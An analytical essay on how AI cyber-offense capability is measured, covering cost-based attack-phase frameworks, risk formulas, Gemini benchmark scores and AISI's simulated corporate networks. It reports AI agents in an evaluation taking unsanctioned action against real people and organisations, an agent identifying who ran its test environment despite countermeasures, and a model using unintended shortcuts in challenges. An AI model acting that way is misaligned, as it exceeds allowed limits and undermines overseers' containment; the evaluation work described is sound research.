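Rodriguez and colleagues criticised existing tests for neglecting persistence, which an intruder sets up during installation, yet their own experts estimated that installation takes only about a thirtieth of the work. Both can be true because human-days measure labour and are a poor guide to risk. Setting up a backdoor may take an expert an afternoon, but a clumsy job could alert the victim and waste months of preparation. A model that made the backdoor harder to notice would help the attacker even if it saved almost no working time. A test suite built only around the phases that take the most labour would miss this, so designers need a second measure, such as how often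 attackers get caught in each phase.

Human-days also measure only time and labour, two of the four kinds of cost that Rodriguez and colleagues set out to consider. The survey holds expertise constant by assuming an expert of median skill, and it covers single attacks, so it does not show how hard it would be to repeat one a thousand times. Expertise and the difficulty of repeating an attack are the costs that matter most to the worry that AI will let unskilled people carry out attacks or help skilled people attack many more targets.

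### Attacks that nobody has yet found worthwhile

The misuse records also have limits. According to TechTarget, the Google report that Rodriguez and colleagues cite for them drew on research conducted during 2024 and focused on government-backed hacking groups and organised influence campaigns. National Law Review's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025) notes that the report dealt with their use of the Gemini web application. Google could see what these groups typed into its own product but not what they did with a downloaded model on their own machines, where a careful attacker has good reason to keep the most sensitive work. Gemini's refusals may also have shaped the record, since people stop making requests that are refused.

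Even a complete record would have covered only what attackers were already trying. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* reports that the groups used Gemini in every phase of an attack and became more productive but gained no new capabilities. ("APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, a well-organised group that pursues its targets over a long time.) A list of tests based on these records will tend to cover familiar attacks done faster.

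Such a list therefore seems unlikely to catch attacks that only AI makes practical. For example, a small company might run custom software in which an expert would need a week to find a flaw. That week would cost $10,000 at the survey's rate, but the company could pay a ransom of perhaps $5,000, so the attack would lose money. If AI cut the cost of finding the flaw to $100, the attack would become profitable, both there and at thousands of other small companies. Because such attacks were not worth doing before, incident databases would contain hardly any of them, and selecting by prevalence would leave them out.

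Consumer price baskets have a similar problem. When one good becomes much cheaper, people buy more of it, so a basket with the old quantities no longer describes what they buy. Attackers will probably switch in the same way.

Rodriguez and colleagues answer that the basket is an evolving collection, which should include anticipated trends as well as known attacks. They intend to keep updating the attack types, the bottlenecks and the tests. Their third criterion, the likely benefit from AI, is also forward-looking. This reply is reasonable, and testing skills that many attacks share also gives some protection, because a model that finds flaws in famous products can probably find them in obscure ones.

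But an update based on new incidents comes only after the first victims have been attacked, and updates have to be frequent. Ten months after its report on 2024, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) wrote that attackers had moved beyond using AI just for productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations. The third criterion depends on the designers' own expectations. If they think AI will be of little use for some attack, they will not build a test for it, so they will have no results that could show they were wrong.

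The list of bottlenecks needs updating as much as the list of attacks, because each phase's share of the work changes as AI makes other phases easier. If AI removed 90% of the work of weaponization and nothing else changed, reconnaissance would rise from 19% of the total work to about 28%. A phase that had taken 7% would cross the 10% threshold without having become any harder. The survey describes attacks without AI, so its list of bottlenecks becomes less accurate as AI improves.

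### Choosing from the catalogue

Other designers start from ATT&CK and try to spread their tests across it. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) includes a challenge built around a single ATT&CK technique for lateral movement, the attacker's spread from one machine to the next. MITRE's *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach. It gives security experts a framework for building their own tests, along with three quite different prototypes. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, a designer places each test along three dimensions: the area of capability (which follows ATT&CK's tactics), the way the attacker uses the AI, and the reasoning the task demands.

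The second dimension is useful because it separates a model that answers an attacker's questions from one that acts alone, a distinction that the seven attack types in DeepMind's basket don't make. One prototype is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about cyberattacks. DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room to measure improvement in later models. In another, models acted as attackers inside CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of attack and defence, and Kouremetis and colleagues reported marked improvement in the Llama and Mixtral families over earlier models. They wanted to avoid all-or-nothing puzzles and relate each result to something real attackers do.

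The main advantage of working from a catalogue is that anyone can check the coverage, which is much harder with a label like "malware". *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes 100 prompts that ask a model for help with individual attacking tasks, and lists the eight ATT&CK tactics they cover. A reader can see that initial access, lateral movement, exfiltration (getting the data out) and impact (destroying or disrupting systems) are missing. The paper states that the list is not exhaustive.

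A catalogue doesn't show which gaps matter, though. ATT&CK gives rare and ubiquitous techniques one entry each, and it doesn't list the resources each one requires. A suite with a test for every tactic could still mostly test things that attackers find easy. Single-technique tests also don't measure the work of combining techniques. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) criticised existing benchmarks for still leaving out command and control and the chaining of exploits, and recommended building new ones from ATT&CK and the kill chain. DeepMind's challenges include some on command and control, so the criticism doesn't apply fully to every benchmark, but the same sort of gap was evidently still common a year after Rodriguez and colleagues described it.

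### Starting from the harm

Murray and colleagues, a group from the non-profit SaferAI and a range of other organisations, begin at the other end, with the damage an attack would do. They divided cyber risk into nine scenarios, which they refined over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts. A scenario specifies more than an attack type does. One, for instance, is ransomware from a group at the third of five levels of skill and resources, where the first level is amateurs and the fifth is the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. They then broke each attack into steps with ATT&CK and estimated the expected damage per year as

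R = N × A × P × D

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the attempts each makes per year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage when it does. They estimated these first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers with AI of a given ability.

The formula covers some things that a survey of human-days leaves out. If AI drew in twice as many attackers, the expected damage would double, even if each attack took as much work as before. The custom-software example would show up as a rise in *N* and *A*. Scenarios can also include attacks that have never happened, so in principle they are less tied to the past. However, somebody has to estimate every term, and evidence is scarce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on method, acknowledges that there is little data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused,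 so the method depends on expert judgement.

Few experts supplied that judgement. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To produce estimates at scale, Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts tended to predict less uplift than the human ones. One expert reviewed each baseline, so the single-reviewer problem applies here too. Murray and colleagues don't recommend using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

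In Murray and colleagues' tentative ranking, based on their models, AI helps most with three of the fourteen tactics then in ATT&CK: execution (running malicious code), impact and initial access. Two of the three are among the tactics missing from the 100 prompts. Weaponization came first in the DeepMind survey, but the two rankings don't contradict each other, because Google's experts estimated where the work lies without AI and Murray and colleagues estimated where AI improves the attacker's chances. A laborious phase can resist automation, and a phase that is quick for an expert can still be where most attackers fail. If designers can run only a few tests, phases that are both laborious and open to help from AI are the obvious place to begin.

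### Whose bottleneck?

The difficulty of a phase depends on the attacker, but many evaluations don't specify one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers should specify the attacker before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Zhang notes that the kill chain and ATT&CK describe behaviour already observed, and proposes describing possible attackers in advance by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

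Zhang's profiles would not reveal which new attacks AI makes possible, but they would make designers consider people who have never appeared in an incident report because they lacked the skill to attack. Such people are becoming more relevant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, recall an earlier study at the research organisation RAND in which people struggled with attacking tasks even with AI's help, which gave no statistically significant uplift. They conclude that AI as of April 2026 makes attacking capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

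DeepMind's survey cannot measure that change. An expert of median skill might need three days for a phase that a novice could not finish in a year. By the survey's measure, AI can save at most three days there, even though it makes the attack possible for the novice. Repeating the survey with a novice as the imagined attacker would probably produce a different list of bottlenecks, which might well include quick but technically demanding phases such as installation.

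## Measuring what AI saves an attacker

A list of expensive phases shows where help from AI could matter. To find out whether a particular model provides that help, testers have to compare the cost of a phase with and without the model. Rodriguez and colleagues base the second half of their framework on this comparison and call the reasoning behind it the cost collapse argument.

They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a drastic fall in the time, money and skill needed for phases of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or possible only for experts, such as vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering (tricking people into helping the attacker). On this argument, AI could be dangerous even if it never does anything a good human hacker couldn't.

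The argument depends on attackers responding to costs. Criminals who attack for money very likely do. An intelligence service that badly wants one particular target may attack it almost regardless of cost, so lower costs would probably lead it to attack more targets rather than determine whether it attacks at all.

### From test results to costs

In the third stage of the framework, testers design evaluations for each bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues want these evaluations to resemble real attacks, with simulated networks, security controls and users, and with noisy data, limited information and defences that the model has to deal with. They suggest four kinds of measurement:

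- *Time to completion* compares how long the AI takes with how long a person or an ordinary tool takes.
- *Success rate* shows how reliably the AI does the task.
- *Capability level required* is the knowledge that the person using the AI still needs. Testers would have to infer it from something else, such as how complicated the prompts need to be.
- *Scalability* is whether the AI can repeat the task against many targets.

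In the fourth stage, testers run the evaluations for the whole basket of attacks and combine the measurements into a "cost differential score" for the model. A higher score means the model could do more to change the economics of attacking.

Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for the score, and there is no obvious way to combine the measurements. Someone has to decide how much a tenfold gain in speed counts compared with, say, a novice becoming able to do an expert's job. Two teams could reasonably weigh these differently and get different scores from the same test runs. Time and success rates are fairly easy to convert into money. Required skill is much harder to convert, because it affects who can attack at all.

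### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how savings in single phases add up. It is an illustration, and Rodriguez and colleagues do not make it themselves. If phase *i* costs *c_i* without AI, and AI makes that phase *s_i* times cheaper, the attack's new total cost is

C = c_1/s_1 + c_2/s_2 + … + c_7/s_7

The table applies this to the average shares from the survey of Google's experts. The first column of numbers shows the cost without AI. The next shows the cost if AI makes weaponization ten times cheaper, and the last shows it if AI also makes reconnaissance ten times cheaper.

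| Phase | Without AI | Weaponization ten times cheaper | Reconnaissance ten times cheaper too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2 | 19.2 | 1.9 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploitation | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Delivery | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Command and control | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Installation | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total (before rounding) | 100.5 | 68.1 | 50.8 |

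A tenfold saving in the most expensive phase cuts the cost of the attack by only about a third, and the same saving in the two most expensive phases cuts it by about half. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, because the parts that do not speed up eventually account for most of the total.

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), one of the company's "critical capability levels" for cyber was help with high-impact attacks that reduces their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. A critical capability level is the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. With the survey's shares, a model would have to help with almost the whole chain to reach a tenfold reduction. Even if it left only installation and command and control untouched, it would have to make the other five phases about 200 times cheaper.

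The result depends on how one averages the thirteen attacks. The table averages percentages, so every attack counts equally. Rodriguez and colleagues also give averages in dollars, which let expensive attacks count for more. In dollars, actions on objectives is by far the largest phase, at $525,000 compared with $206,700 for weaponization, and making weaponization ten times cheaper saves only 22%. Almost all of that $525,000 comes from SolarWinds. Without it the average is $16,500, which implies that replicating this phase of the SolarWinds operation would cost roughly $6.6 million. Defenders worried about ordinary data theft should therefore use different weights from those worried about long espionage operations.

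So far the calculation covers the cost of an attempt, but attempts fail. If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is

C / p

If an attempt costs $200,000 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $1 million on average. If AI halves the cost of an attempt and the success rate stays the same, a success costs $500,000. But if AI also lowers the success rate to one in ten, a success costs $1 million again and the attacker saves nothing.

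Making an attack more reliable can save an attacker as much as making it cheaper. An attack with seven phases, each of which works 90% of the time, succeeds 48% of the time. If AI raised each phase to 95% without making any of them cheaper, the attack would succeed 70% of the time, and the cost of a success would fall by nearly a third. A tenfold reduction in the cost of weaponization would save about as much.

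The formula also quantifies the value of stealth during installation, which takes little work in the survey. If half of all attacks fail because the victim notices the backdoor, a model that prevents detection halves the cost per successful attack.

*C/p* may overstate the cost of failure, because an attacker who fails early avoids the cost of the later phases and can often reuse the same tools on the next victim. But failure may also cost more than estimated, because a failed attempt can warn the victim or lead the police to the attacker.

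### The first results

Rodriguez and colleagues first applied their framework to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old. They used 50 unpublished CTF challenges and allowed the model 30 commands on each. It solved 11:

| Difficulty | What the challenges require | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| "Strawman" | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
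| Medium | Several steps, such as combining exploits | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and a difficult implementation | 1 of 12 |

The model often used the wrong options in its commands or invented ones that didn't exist, and these mistakes hurt its performance most in long tasks. It also fell back on generic strategies or tried small variations of an idea that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They thought AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

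They also grouped the challenges by skill. The model succeeded on 40% of those in operational security (staying hidden and hard to identify), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in information gathering and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities. They suggest the model did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

These percentages are less reliable than they look because each group contained few challenges. If each challenge belongs to only one group, the only counts that fit both the percentages and the total of 11 out of 50 are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The model would then have solved only one challenge in information gathering and one in exploitation, and one more success in information gathering would have doubled the rate there to 22%. The groups may also have differed in difficulty. If the operational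 security challenges were easier on average, the model would have scored higher on them without being any better at hiding.

This weakens the suggestion by Flynn and colleagues that AI could be particularly effective at evasion and persistence. The test results behind that view seem to consist of about six solved puzzles, which is weak evidence that AI is especially good at evasion, though it is a good reason to test evasion more thoroughly.

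The first application also did not reach the framework's own goal. Rodriguez and colleagues report success rates, one of their four measurements, and a heatmap of where AI might reduce costs, with a row for each of six attack types and a column for each phase. They do not report a cost differential score, which would require converting success rates into savings.

A crude way to convert success rates into savings is to assume that the success rate equals the share of a phase's work that the model does for free. Malware development could then stand for weaponization, information gathering for reconnaissance, and operational security for installation and command and control, the phases to which Rodriguez and colleagues mainly relate it. Exploitation has its own group, and no group clearly matches the other two phases. With the survey's shares, the model would cut the cost of an attack by about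 17%. Malware development would contribute almost 11 percentage points of this and operational security less than 4, even though the model's success rate was highest in operational security. A defender who looked only at success rates would therefore worry most about operational security, although the model would save the attacker more on malware development.

The 17% is not a serious estimate of how much Gemini 2.0 Flash would save an attacker. The tasks within a phase don't all take the same amount of work, and a model may solve the ones an expert would finish in minutes. Someone also has to check the model's work and fit it into the rest of the attack. On the other hand, a person working with the model might get much further than the model did alone. To replace the crude assumption with evidence, testers would have to time people doing the same phase with and without the model.

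### How later Gemini models did

Google DeepMind kept the challenges as its "key skills" benchmark and made some of them harder by making them more realistic. By August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, had solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 17 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025).

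Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the eleven challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both, because they judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. Without those two, the score would be 9 of 12, still a large improvement on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved one hard challenge.

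Some of the improvement may not have come from the models. Gemini 3 Pro ran in a harness that prompted it to plan and revise its plans, and it could search the web. The November report also lists the Gemini 2.5 models as having solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, although Deep Think had solved only 4 in August. Google DeepMind probably changed the test conditions or the way it pooled the results.

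The way Google DeepMind counts successes is a bigger problem for measuring costs. It gave the models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The count is useful for finding out whether a model can solve a challenge at all, but the cost of a success depends on the share of attempts that succeed. Models with success rates of 1% and 90% could easily get the same count.

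How much failed attempts matter depends on the phase of the attack. An attacker can develop an exploit privately and throw away 199 failed versions, paying for little more than the computing. But 199 failed logins to a company's server would probably get the attacker noticed.

By late 2025 the best models could solve nearly all the old challenges, and Google DeepMind had added 13 harder ones that simulate complete attacks and extend coverage to all seven attack types in the basket. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the new challenges from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had passed its alert threshold, which warns that a critical level may be near, but had not reached the critical level. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a model can be very good at individual tasks without making a whole attack ten times cheaper. But a score of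 0 out of 13 doesn't show how much work the model would have saved a person who stepped in whenever it got stuck.

Google DeepMind had also redefined the critical level, replacing the tenfold cost reduction with enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is closer to what matters, since a small saving on a devastating attack can be worse than a large saving on a trivial one. But it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with cost estimates could have argued about whether a model had reached a tenfold reduction, whereas the new wording leaves more to the judgement of Google's experts.

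That judgement still depends partly on costs. Google DeepMind describes the tests as a way to learn how much, on average, attackers should expect the model to reduce their costs. For each major attack it studied, it also estimated the proportion of every phase that AI could foreseeably automate. These proportions are very close to the *s_i* in the worked example, because automating 90% of a phase at no cost makes it ten times cheaper. However, the headline results are still the number of challenges solved and a verdict on the critical level.

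Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but again passed only the alert threshold. It doesn't give the number of tasks solved. With Deep Think mode on, the model did considerably worse once the testers accounted for the cost of running it, and it didn't appear more capable even when they let it use a great deal of computation. Any estimate of what an attacker saves should include the cost of running the AI, because a model that does a task more cleverly can still be the more expensive way to do it.

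The latest assessment is less reassuring. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that the frontier safety summary for Google's autumn 2026 model "cannot rule out various thresholds". Google DeepMind uses this phrase when the evidence no longer rules out that a model has reached a critical level, and it then applies safeguards as if the model had. The phrase covers several kinds of risk and doesn't indicate how much cheaper a cyberattack would be.

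### When cheaper attacks mean more attacks

A fall in the cost of attacking does not lead to a proportional rise in the number of attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* discusses what would stop criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind per week from carrying out 2,000. It could be a *rate-limiting step*, which gets much harder the more often attackers do it, for example because they run out of vulnerable companies. It could also be a *thermostatic effect*, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as police action, retaliation or more suspicious victims.

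On this view, an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, no important thermostatic effect sets in, and defenders do not benefit as much. This is a serious objection to measuring danger by cost savings, because AI could make an expensive phase nearly free while barely changing the number of attacks.

Golden Gate Institute gives the example of denial-of-service attacks. Attackers who flood a network with generic traffic need many hijacked machines and a profitable, unprotected victim. AI does little to increase the supply of either, so these attacks may grow only slightly. Other attacks imitate real users, for instance by filling in a website's forms, and the attacker has to adapt them to each site. AI can do that work, and Golden Gate Institute expects these attacks to increase. A test suite that treated denial of service as one attack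 type would not show this difference.

Golden Gate Institute's model also includes steps that the seven-phase chain omits. A data thief still has to sell the data or extort its owner, and then launder the money. The institute calls the DeepMind work far more comprehensive and detailed than its own, but objects that the work leaves out these "softer" skills and the balance between attack and defence, and does not predict which kinds of attack will increase. If money laundering limits how many ransomware attacks a gang can profit from, cheaper malware will not help the gang much.

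The condition that AI must help with *every* rate-limiting step is probably too strict, because cheaper technical work alone can increase the number of attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attack brings in $1,000 and criminals keep attacking until the next attack would cost that much. At 1,000 attacks per week, the next one costs $600 in technical work and $400 in finding a victim. If AI reduces the technical work to $60, criminals can spend up to $940 on finding a victim. The number of attacks per week then rises by 540 if each additional attack raises the cost of finding the next victim by $1, but by only 54 if it raises that cost by $10.

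AI helps with the same step and saves the same amount in both cases, yet attacks rise by 54% in one and 5.4% in the other. Help with part of the chain can therefore increase attacks substantially, as long as the remaining steps don't become harder too quickly. Golden Gate Institute is right that a tester can't learn this from the model alone. But it bases its own predictions about particular steps on judgement rather than measurement, and nobody seems to have good data on how quickly victims become harder to find.

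If AI halves the cost of an attempt, *C*, and defenders use AI to halve its chance of success, *p*, then the cost of a success, *C/p*, stays the same. A test with no defenders measures only the change in *C*. Defenders may also benefit later than attackers, since a company can take months to install a patch. Attacks could rise in the meantime even if both sides eventually gain equally.

With a good cost measure, a defender could find out which phase has become cheaper, and a developer could find out whether a new model saves attackers more than the previous one. Both could also rule out some claims about savings, because help with one phase can't save more labour than that phase takes. To predict how many attacks will follow, they would need to know much more about attackers' profits, the supply of victims and how defenders respond.

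In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the think tank CSIS recommends that evaluators state which bottleneck a model weakens and how this changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required. It also recommends stating what human help is still needed, which physical constraints remain, and whether the same capability may strengthen defence. These details would make solve counts more useful. Two models that each solve 11 of 12 hard challenges could save an attacker very different amounts of work if one needs an expert to connect the steps and the other needs only a novice to start it.

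## Multi-step attacks in simulated networks

Testers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to find out whether an agent can connect the steps of an attack by itself. The agent starts at one point in the network and has to reach a distant objective.

Much of the public evidence comes from AISI, which used to adapt public CTF challenges for its tests. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute had switched to building its own ranges because CTF tasks were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. He wanted ranges with a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

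### How a cyber range works

The tester first chooses where the agent starts. An agent that starts outside the network can reach only what the company exposes to the public, so it has to break in. An agent that starts inside skips the break-in, as if an employee had already opened an infected attachment. Starting inside is a good way to study what happens after a break-in, but an agent that succeeds from there hasn't shown that it could have got in.

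The objective has to be something the tester can check easily, such as a secret that only someone in control of the last machine could obtain. Other machines lie between the agent's starting point and that last machine, and the agent usually can't reach all of them directly. It takes over one machine, searches it for passwords and connections, and uses them to reach the next. Much of what it finds is useless, and nobody tells it which parts matter.

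This calls for abilities that isolated tasks hardly test. The agent may need a password it found many hours earlier, and it has to choose between several possible routes and notice when one is a dead end. Small error rates also add up. If an attack has *n* steps and the agent gets through each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is

q^n

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish only 19% of 32-step attacks, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish 72%. An agent can therefore look nearly perfect on isolated tasks and still fail most long attacks. A small gain in per-step reliability can also cause a sudden jump in the number of attacks it completes.

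Because complete attacks can be rare, testers also count the steps an agent gets through. This gives a weaker model partial credit and shows roughly where it stopped. But the steps differ in difficulty and in how much they matter to a victim. An agent that stops at step 31 of 32 may have failed to get the data it was after, while a ransomware gang could do serious damage from a much earlier step.

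A range also has to contain the agent. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test environment. In another experiment, an agent inside AISI's test platform worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures. Containment can conflict with realism, because a well-contained agent lacks the internet access that real attackers have.

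### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack that runs from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's longest isolated task takes an expert 12 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished.

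Much of the difference between Mythos Preview's and Opus 4.6's averages comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview got past its usual stopping point and finished. It completed about 220 steps over ten runs, 96 of them in those three. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not far beyond Opus 4.6's average.

The steps probably also varied in difficulty. If they had all been equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs would have had a success rate of about 96% per step, and its unfinished runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average. They actually ended after about 18, which suggests that the main obstacles came later in the attack. A defender would want to know what those obstacles were, but the average number of steps doesn't show this.

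The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. In the simple model above, raising the success rate per step from about 96% to 98% would be enough to double the completion rate. With ten runs for each version, some of the difference may also be chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That result is too close to the first Mythos Preview result to show which model was the better attacker.

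AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Ghanem had wanted defensive tools in AISI's ranges more than a year earlier, so the institute evidently knew about this gap.

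AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a type of operational technology (computers that run physical equipment). In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-type IT section. AISI pointed out that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 didn't complete the range either. The later version of Mythos Preview did, making it the first model to complete both ranges.

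A simulated network that ends with an industrial target may mostly measure the skills an agent needs to reach that target. Testers could measure an agent's ability to attack the target separately by starting some runs inside the industrial part of the network. Without such runs, it would have been a mistake to tell a power company in April that models couldn't attack its control systems.

### Zero Energy

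In April, AISI expected ranges without defences to soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It then built several harder ranges and published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to compromise.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

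Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises the technical report. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate "forests" for corporate work, management, and research and development. A forest is a self-contained installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection (security software on each machine) looks for malicious activity.

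Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. It had access to the network but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To prove this, it had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password there. AISI gave the models only this objective.

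| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Excluding that run seems fair, and counting it as a failure would only lower the success rate to 92%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run beat the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines reported this time as five hours. The median run is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. It took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens.

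Even the median cost of $168 would pay for only roughly 40 minutes of an expert's time at the rate in the survey of Google's experts, about $2,000 per working day. But that cost covers only the use of the model, not the people who set up the attack and use the access it gains. It is also the cost of one run on one network, and an attacker would pay for failures on other networks too.

The range was already too easy for success rates to distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times faster and cost about 60% less. Time and cost are also closer to what Rodriguez and colleagues wanted an evaluation to measure.

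AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two of them solved it the first time AISI tested them. This could easily happen again because hard ranges take so long to build. Zero Energy took slightly longer to build than 4.7 months, which was AISI's February estimate of the doubling time on its isolated tasks.

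The results don't show how much better the Astra models are than Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that the tests showed the Astra models were far more capable at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but the published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so the comparison relies on results from two different networks. AISI expects to test models from other developers later.

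### How far the caveats change the result

The most important caveat is that the models could skip the first step of the attack. AISI meant them to start outside the company's protected network and break into its outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router in the range let them make connections that appeared to come from inside. They could then directly reach protected services, including the servers that manage Windows accounts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes an AISI statement that describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise".

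The Zero Energy result is therefore evidence of what the models could do once inside the network, but not that they could have broken in from outside. They had no login details and still had to gain control of the research systems. Real intruders often get inside by ordinary means. The Target thieves used a supplier's password, and the attack on Ireland's health service began with a malicious spreadsheet. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if its runs had the same fault, the easier start wasn't enough by itself.

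AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version. It will also test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. That should show how much of the success depended on the mistake.

AISI had turned off Windows' virtualization-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of the system from the rest, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. This also disabled Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. The models' goal was to obtain a login secret, so the omission could have mattered a good deal. It's hard to tell how much without repeating the runs with Credential Guard on, or at least checking whether the routes the models found would still have worked.

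The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The missing updates might have closed some of the routes. This caveat seems less serious, because many real companies are a few months behind on updates.

Other differences from a real company could have made the range easier or harder. Zero Energy was small, which left the models less to search through. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on to manage logins, according to Help Net Security's coverage of the report. Attacking a cloud login system takes partly different skills, which the range didn't test.

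Zero Energy also had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in most companies. This probably made the attack harder, because the models couldn't trick an employee, find a password left in a shared document, or start with a server that nobody had updated in years. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. This is an expert's judgement about networks he knows, and tests on Zero Energy can't measure that share.

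The objective was also narrow. Runs ended once a model controlled the research systems, so it didn't have to find valuable files, copy them out unnoticed or keep its access for weeks. An intruder with full administrative control has usually done the hardest technical work, but a company can still limit the damage by noticing what the intruder does next.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This was sensible for a test of capability, but it means the success rates don't apply to the versions the public can use. A criminal would have to get past the safeguards or obtain a model without them.

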